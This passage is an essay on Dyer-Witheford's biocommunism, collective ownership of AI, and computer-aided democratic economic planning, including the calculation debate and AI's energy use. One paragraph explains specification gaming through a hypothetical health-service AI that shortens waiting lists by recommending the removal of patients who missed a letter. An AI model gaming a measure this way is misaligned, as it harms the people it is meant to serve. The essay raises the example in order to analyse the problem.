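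He now rejects two ways of separating technology's good effects from its bad ones. One is to assume that what harms people under capitalism will benefit them after it, and the other is to assume that a technology becomes benign when workers use it against capital. He argues that both fail because the same industrial growth that has reduced abject poverty has also heated the planet. For example, a gas-fired power station that supplies a data centre emits the same amount of carbon whether the data centre is owned privately or collectively.

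Dyer-Witheford treats the dispute between Bernes and Toscano as unresolved. In his view, the technology may be locked into capitalism, or it may become convertible in ways that look implausible today once profit loses its power. This position is more honest than certainty either way, but it weakens the argument for expropriation, because AI would have to be expropriated before anyone could find out whether it can serve other ends.

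### What biocommunist AI would be for

Biocommunism is Dyer-Witheford's later proposal for a successor to capitalism that plans for equality within ecological limits. At the end of *Cybernetic Circulation Complex*, Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni describe the AI that a biocommunist society would build. Developers would train it on different problems and on "differently compiled data sets". Its first aim would be medical, ecological and social care, which companies now subordinate to profit. They argue that this would produce a different form of intelligence.

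They also require that biocommunist AI pose no existential threat to humans, which they call being "human aligned". AI researchers usually mean more by alignment, namely that a system reliably does what its developers or users intend. A system too weak to threaten humanity could still often fail to do this.

The two authors also suggest that if AIs ever showed some form of machine life, which they call "a very big if", biocommunists might let them develop in ways that serve no human purpose, so long as they did no harm to people. Such AIs might have mathematical, artistic or philosophical capacities of their own. They write that "no intelligence should be enslaved to writing advertisements for JPMorgan". Biocommunism asks humans to respect other forms of life, and this suggestion extends that respect to machines.

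Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni are suspicious of corporate support for alignment. They argue that the largest technology companies support regulation because they want a framework exempting them from liability for catastrophes. Licensing rules might also keep smaller competitors out. Both authors also criticize those who want AI to develop "in the wild", without guardrails, since in practice this means an unconstrained market.

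The record is more mixed than they suggest when they call the companies "eager advocates". In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models and let the state sue over serious harm. The governor vetoed it. Their opposition is consistent with the charge that companies want to avoid liability, but hard to reconcile with the idea that they want strict rules. We also can't judge whether a rule would work from a company's motive for supporting it, since a licence could protect the largest companies and also stop a dangerous release.

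### How much ownership would settle

Collective ownership would change who receives the income from AI and who has the right to decide what it does. It would remove shareholders' demands for a return, which are one reason to release systems in a hurry. It wouldn't end rivalry with companies and governments abroad or settle conflicts among the new owners. For example, warehouse workers might vote for a slower pace while patients waiting for supplies wanted a faster one.

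Other socialists have tried to design institutions for such conflicts. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* describes a scheme by Aaron Benanav in which firms compete on democratically chosen measures and cannot hoard their earnings. "Technical Associations" would organise training and expertise across sectors, and people would revise the measures as they learned from the results. The scheme is far more detailed than a general right of workers and subordinated groups to take part in making AI, but it leaves the technical problems for others to solve.

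One problem is how to turn care into something a machine can learn. Suppose a public health service trains a system to shorten its waiting lists. The system may learn to recommend removing patients who failed to answer a letter, which would shorten the lists but harm those patients. AI researchers call this specification gaming. It happens when the measure used to train a system differs from what people want, and a public owner with good intentions can choose such a measure just as a private one can. The public owner may be more willing to admit and correct the mistake once it notices it.

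The demand for different data also leaves open whether to adjust an existing model or train a new one. Developers first train a large language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and then adjust its behaviour with selected examples and ratings. A collective that expropriated such a model could redo the adjustment fairly cheaply, but the model would keep whatever it had absorbed from a web full of advertising and corporate prose. Training a new model would give the collective more control, but would require a great deal of computing power and a new collection of data. For a system devoted to care, this data would have to include medical and social records, which many people would have good reasons to withhold from any owner.

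The hardest problem is to allow AIs purposes of their own while ruling out existential threats. This would require knowing what a system's purposes were and whether it would keep to them as it became more capable, and developers have no reliable way to find out today. Without one, a biocommunist society would have to restrict the AIs it hoped to let flourish, or accept a risk that Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni say it must exclude.

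## Using AI in a democratically planned economy

A society that owned its AI collectively would still have to decide how much bread, steel and electricity to produce. Under democratic planning, people make these decisions together instead of leaving them to markets and profit. Economists have argued for a century about whether anyone could do this competently, and since the 1960s much of the argument has concerned computers.

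### The socialist calculation debate

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist government could not calculate rationally. Suppose it has two designs for a power station, one using more steel and the other more labour. Under capitalism, engineers add up the cost of each design and pick the cheaper one. If the state owns every steel mill and every building firm, nobody buys or sells steel, so it has no market price and the engineers have no common unit for comparing the designs.

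Friedrich Hayek's objection concerned knowledge. In a 1945 essay, he argued that when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users everywhere economise without having to know whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for the metal. A planning office would have to collect what millions of people know about their own workshops and needs, much of which they would never put in a report. A review in Cosmonaut also attributes to Hayek the objection that a planned economy has nobody in the entrepreneur's role and so misses the innovation that capitalism produces.

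The Polish socialist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself and adjust them whenever it saw a shortage or a surplus. By 1967 he thought the reply had become much simpler, because planners could solve the equations on a computer in less than a second.

Soviet computer scientists attempted something like this. Dyer-Witheford describes their project in *Red Plenty Platforms* (2013), an essay named after Francis Spufford's novel about them. They used input-output tables, which show how much of each industry's product other industries use up, and linear programming, Leonid Kantorovich's method for finding the best combination of production techniques to meet a target. They gave up after about a decade because Soviet computers were much too weak and officials saw the project as a threat to their power. In Chile, Salvador Allende's government began a more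 decentralised system, Project Cybersyn, with the British cybernetician Stafford Beer, but the military coup of 1973 ended it.

### Labour time and supercomputers

Dyer-Witheford thought in 2013 that faster computers and better data were on course to overcome the calculation problem. He relied mainly on *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), by the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell, which answers Mises by using labour time as the common unit. People would earn a certificate for each hour of work and exchange it for goods that took an hour to make. Shops would cancel the certificates they received, so nobody could invest them and become a capitalist. A tax on labour time would pay for public investment.

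The economist Alec Nove objected in 1983 that a plan would have to cover some 12 million products. A table with a row and a column for each would have 144 trillion cells. Cockshott and Cottrell answer that almost all the cells are empty, because most products are not used directly to make most others. If each product directly uses a hundred others, for example, only 1.2 billion cells are filled, and a program can go through them repeatedly until the totals settle. The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated that a desktop computer would need about a thousand years to find the best possible plan, which is a harder task than finding one that balances. Hardware has also improved enormously. The main Soviet planning computer of 1969 performed about 800,000 operations a second, and the first machine publicly confirmed to be more than a trillion times faster entered service in 2022.

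The arithmetic therefore looks manageable, but the data are a bigger problem. Dyer-Witheford recognised that, for Hayek, some of the necessary numbers don't exist until people trade. He answered with the example of Walmart, which by the mid-2000s was tracking 680 million distinct products a week and reordering stock automatically. This shows that a large organisation can coordinate a vast range of goods, but Walmart's data record what people bought at market prices, which weakens the example as an answer to Hayek. Cockshott and Cottrell have a better answer. In their scheme, people would still choose how to spend their certificates, and planners would expand production of whatever sold for more than its labour cost. But this keeps something like a market for consumer goods, and it gives planners less help with machinery, which nobody buys with certificates.

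Cockshott and Cottrell come from a centralist Leninist tradition, so Dyer-Witheford looked to other writers for democratic ways to plan. In 1957, Cornelius Castoriadis proposed a "plan factory" whose staff would calculate several plans and their consequences, then leave the choice to a vote. In the participatory economics of Michael Albert and Robin Hahnel, councils of workers and consumers propose what they want to make and use. Facilitation boards return the proposals for revision until they are close enough to one another to put a few plans to a vote.

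Critics complain that democratic planning would take endless meetings. Hahnel replies that shopping, taxes and personal finances already take a great deal of time. In 2013, Dyer-Witheford suggested handing part of the work to "communist software agents", programs that would negotiate with each other within limits set by the people they represent, such as a ceiling on emissions. This was speculative at the time, but the AI agents of late 2026 could plausibly do much of it. The risk is that most people would leave the default settings alone, giving whoever wrote them enormous influence over the plan.

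### Why planning capacity is not enough

*Red Plenty Platforms* also considers whether automation, free copying and home fabrication could make planning unnecessary. Dyer-Witheford concluded that such plenty would make planning more necessary, because a small factory in every home would speed up global warming. He nevertheless called his vision in keeping with left accelerationism, which he and his co-authors criticised six years later in *Inhuman Power*. Bozkurt reports that the book's conclusion rejects the idea that AI's ability to solve complex planning problems leads directly to socialism. According to Khreiche, the authors saw more promise in radical ecosocialist, degrowth and deceleration movements.

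Walmart planned on a huge scale, but it is a weak example of socialism because it stayed a private business with badly paid workers. Better planning software would have left its owners in charge, so the authors insist on collective ownership. The change since 2013 is smaller than it seems, because Dyer-Witheford had already written that a planned communism would have to emerge from breakdowns and conflicts and was not historically inevitable.

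Even under collective ownership, a computer can't settle what a plan should achieve. As an illustration, take an invented economy with two products, goods and energy. Making a unit of goods uses 0.2 units of energy, and making a unit of energy uses 0.1 units of goods. People want 80 units of goods and 40 of energy for themselves. If *x* is the total output of goods and *y* the total output of energy, then

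*x* = 80 + 0.1*y*

*y* = 40 + 0.2*x*

A program can solve this in rounds. Producing 80 units of goods and 40 of energy uses another 16 units of energy and 4 of goods. Producing those takes another 0.8 units of energy and 1.6 of goods, and after one more round the totals are very close to the solution, about 85.7 units of goods and 57.1 of energy. If each unit of goods emits 1 unit of carbon and each unit of energy emits 3, the economy emits about 257 units of carbon.

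Now suppose people decide to cap emissions at 200. At least two plans would do it.

| Plan | Goods for people | Energy for people | Total goods | Total energy | Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 80 | 40 | 85.7 | 57.1 | 257 |
| Cut both equally (about 22%) | 62.2 | 31.1 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 200 |
| Keep the goods, cut energy use (about 45%) | 80 | 21.9 | 83.9 | 38.7 | 200 |

The computer can calculate both plans, and any number in between, but it has no basis for choosing between them. People in a cold region might prefer the first, and people in a warm one the second. A market with a carbon price could also meet the cap, but the outcome would then depend on what people could afford. The case for planning therefore rests more on who gets to choose than on better calculation.

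Both plans also depend on correct coefficients, such as the 0.2 units of energy per unit of goods. Suppose factories report 0.2 but use 0.3. If energy producers make up the difference, the plan with equal cuts emits about 221 and breaks the cap. Managers have reason to understate energy use if they want their plant to look clean, and to overstate it if they fear a tight ration. Nove found that false reports of this kind did serious damage in the Soviet Union. Meters can catch some of them, but can't show how much energy a factory would use if its workers reorganised it in an untried way. Hayek thought no planning office could collect this kind of knowledge.

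### Biocommunism as a planning proposal

Dyer-Witheford used the word "biocommunism" in a 2008 conference paper and reworked the idea in a 2022 essay, *Biocommie: Power and Catastrophe*. The notes to a Future Histories podcast interview, *Nick Dyer-Witheford on Biocommunism*, define it as "a communism emerging from the catastrophes capital now inflicts" on life. Planning in such a society would have to concentrate on disaster relief, which in a warming world includes flood defences, moving people out of uninhabitable areas, reforestation and a larger health service.

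Dyer-Witheford summarised the 2022 proposal in his discussion with Rübner Hansen and Leonardi. Growth of production would no longer be "the prime directive". He said that consumption taxes on the world's rich, maximum incomes, planetary energy rationing and changed diets might matter more than new technology. Research into cleaner production would continue, but the plan wouldn't depend on breakthroughs that might come too late or make things worse. He also mentioned a "high-tech de-growth" that networks and algorithms would help coordinate.

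Rationing and income limits determine who bears the cuts, which the two-product example leaves out. A household that heats a swimming pool can lose 45 per cent of its energy fairly comfortably, but one that heats a single room can't. Under a carbon tax, the first household can pay to keep using as much energy, whereas a per-person ration makes it cut back.

Dyer-Witheford put an objection from the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson to the other two. Robinson dislikes the word "degrowth" because at least two billion people live in misery and need more than they have. Leonardi answered, quoting the economist Timothée Parrique, that lower consumption in rich regions would free resources for poor ones. That is right, but someone would still have to plan and enforce the transfer. Rübner Hansen said people will go on hoping for growth as long as it means jobs, wages and welfare. He thinks degrowth can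 win mass support only along with communist measures such as socialising housing, land and utilities. This seems a good argument, since people who are sure of a home have much less to fear from a shrinking economy.

In their 2025 book, Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni call themselves "degrowth communists", then soften this to communists who don't regard growth as an overriding imperative. They propose "cybernetic distributed planning", which has to count both the labour that keeps digital networks running and the networks' ecological footprint. In the two-product example, suppose the planning network uses 2 units of energy. This adds about 6 units of carbon emissions once the goods needed to produce that energy are included. Equal cuts for everyone else then have to be about 25 per cent instead of 22. Planners can use this calculation to check whether the network saves more carbon than it adds.

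Neither Dyer-Witheford's summary of the 2022 essay nor the closing pages of the 2025 book identifies which institutions would make these decisions. In the book, Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni call for "new forms of communal, planetary decision-making", but they don't name an assembly, an electorate or a procedure for resolving disagreements between regions. This is a serious gap in a proposal that includes planetary energy rationing. *Red Plenty Platforms* was more specific, describing competing plans and layered assemblies.

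### Schaupp's sensing apparatus

*Democratising the forces of re/production*, a University of Basel working paper by the sociologist Simon Schaupp (2023), gives AI a more definite role. Schaupp argues that planning distinguishes degrowth from a recession, and that most degrowth writers don't explain how they would plan. He wants AI to work as a "sensing apparatus" that surveys what people need and uses climate and earth science to project the ecological effects of each economic option before people choose one.

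His model is climate science, which combines readings from weather stations and satellites all over the world in shared computer models. Dyer-Witheford had used the same example in 2013, and both took it from the historian Paul Edwards. It is a better precedent than Walmart for this purpose because the data describe physical conditions that prices largely fail to reflect. But the comparison is limited, because planners depend on information from factories and households that have something to gain from a false answer, a problem climate scientists don't have when they measure the atmosphere.

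Schaupp wants the ecological constraints to be "socially deliberated boundaries" instead of limits prescribed by scientists. In the example, people would debate whether the cap should be 200 or 180. An assembly can decide how much risk to accept, but it can't change how much warming a given amount of carbon causes, so it could still choose a cap that leads to disaster. Schaupp points to the climate assemblies that some activists demand, which would include workers from the affected firms as well as outsiders. This proposal is more specific than biocommunism about who would take part, but it leaves open what happens when two assemblies disagree.

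He also criticises other digital planners for concentrating on how goods are distributed and neglecting work. Workers already manipulate or sabotage the algorithms that manage them, and he sees no reason for them to stop just because the algorithms serve a democratic plan. He adds that most planning schemes leave out care. He cites an estimate that care makes up 64 per cent of all work in Germany, most of it unpaid. A planner who counted only paid hours would think that closing a nursery saved labour, even though parents would then do the same work at home.

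### Who controls the planners

Anyone who sets energy rations and directs investment for a whole society has more power over people than any single employer has today. The usual reply is that planning need not be authoritarian as long as people always have more than one plan to choose from, an argument Dyer-Witheford takes from Castoriadis and the critic Raymond Williams. In *Artificial intelligence, human flourishing*, Paul Demarty (2025), who writes for the socialist paper Weekly Worker, finds it inconceivable that anyone could plan effectively without machine learning. He therefore wants planners to publish the source code and training data of their systems, so that laypeople can judge them with help from experts.

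Publication works better for some systems than for others. Anyone with a calculator can check that the plans in the table balance and stay under the cap, even if they couldn't have found those plans themselves. But reading a large neural network's code wouldn't let them check its forecast of winter energy demand, and publishing data on what each household uses would reveal a lot about the people in it. Planners could meet most of Demarty's aim by using machine learning for forecasts and proposals while keeping the plan itself in a form that outsiders can verify.

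Neither reply covers planners who ignore the vote. Workers could strike against them, but *Inhuman Power* warns that AI may make capital independent of labour, and AI could make a planning authority independent of labour too. The warning therefore also applies to a planned economy, unless people outside the authority keep some means of stopping it.

### The energy that AI uses

Digital networks also add to the ecological damage that biocommunist planning is supposed to limit. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption, though AI accounted for only part of this. It expected data centres' use to more than double by 2030, with AI as the main cause. Schaupp acknowledges that digital technology needs energy, minerals and cooling water. He considers it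 reasonable to assume that a society could keep some of this infrastructure without catastrophe, but does not estimate how much.

Calculating a plan would use very little electricity. One of the fastest supercomputers of 2022 draws a little over 20 megawatts, so running it continuously for a year would take about 0.2 terawatt-hours, roughly a two-thousandth of what data centres used in 2024. The objection about energy use applies more strongly to the systems around the calculation, such as sensors in every product and software agents that negotiate constantly for billions of people. A degrowth economy could do its planning with fairly modest equipment, but it would have to justify the rest case by case.

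### Individuals and the species

The philosopher Philip Højme worries instead that putting the human species first is dangerous. His *On the Possibilities for Future communisms* (2023) responds to the 2008 version of biocommunism, which Dyer-Witheford based on the young Marx's idea of species-being. In that version, humanity can recognise itself as a species and direct its own development. Højme illustrates the danger with the Kyoto School, a group of twentieth-century Japanese philosophers. One of them, Tanabe Hajime, held that society comes before the individuals in it, and some commentators read this as a justification for turning the citizens of imperial Japan into tools of the state. Another, Miki Kiyoshi, objected and gave priority to each person's creative power.

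Højme therefore wants to base biocommunism on sensitivity to individual suffering. He draws on Judith Butler's concept of a grievable life, one whose loss other people would mourn, and asks what happens to people whose lives society doesn't regard as grievable. He also wants biocommunists to remain willing to revise their idea of a good life.

The historical warning applies only partly. Nationalists could use Tanabe's "species" because it meant a particular society or culture, while Dyer-Witheford meant all of humanity. But even without nationalism, a planner who looks only at totals can do great harm. For example, a 45 per cent cut in energy use might be bearable on average but kill someone who depends on a ventilator at home.

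Planners couldn't choose between the two plans by considering suffering alone, since each would hurt different people, and they would still need totals for the whole species to know how much carbon it can emit. Højme's principle works better as a constraint that nobody's ration may fall below what that person needs to live, whatever plan people choose. Planners could easily add this constraint to the equations, but they would first have to learn what each person needs, and some of the people with the greatest needs are the least likely to appear in the data.
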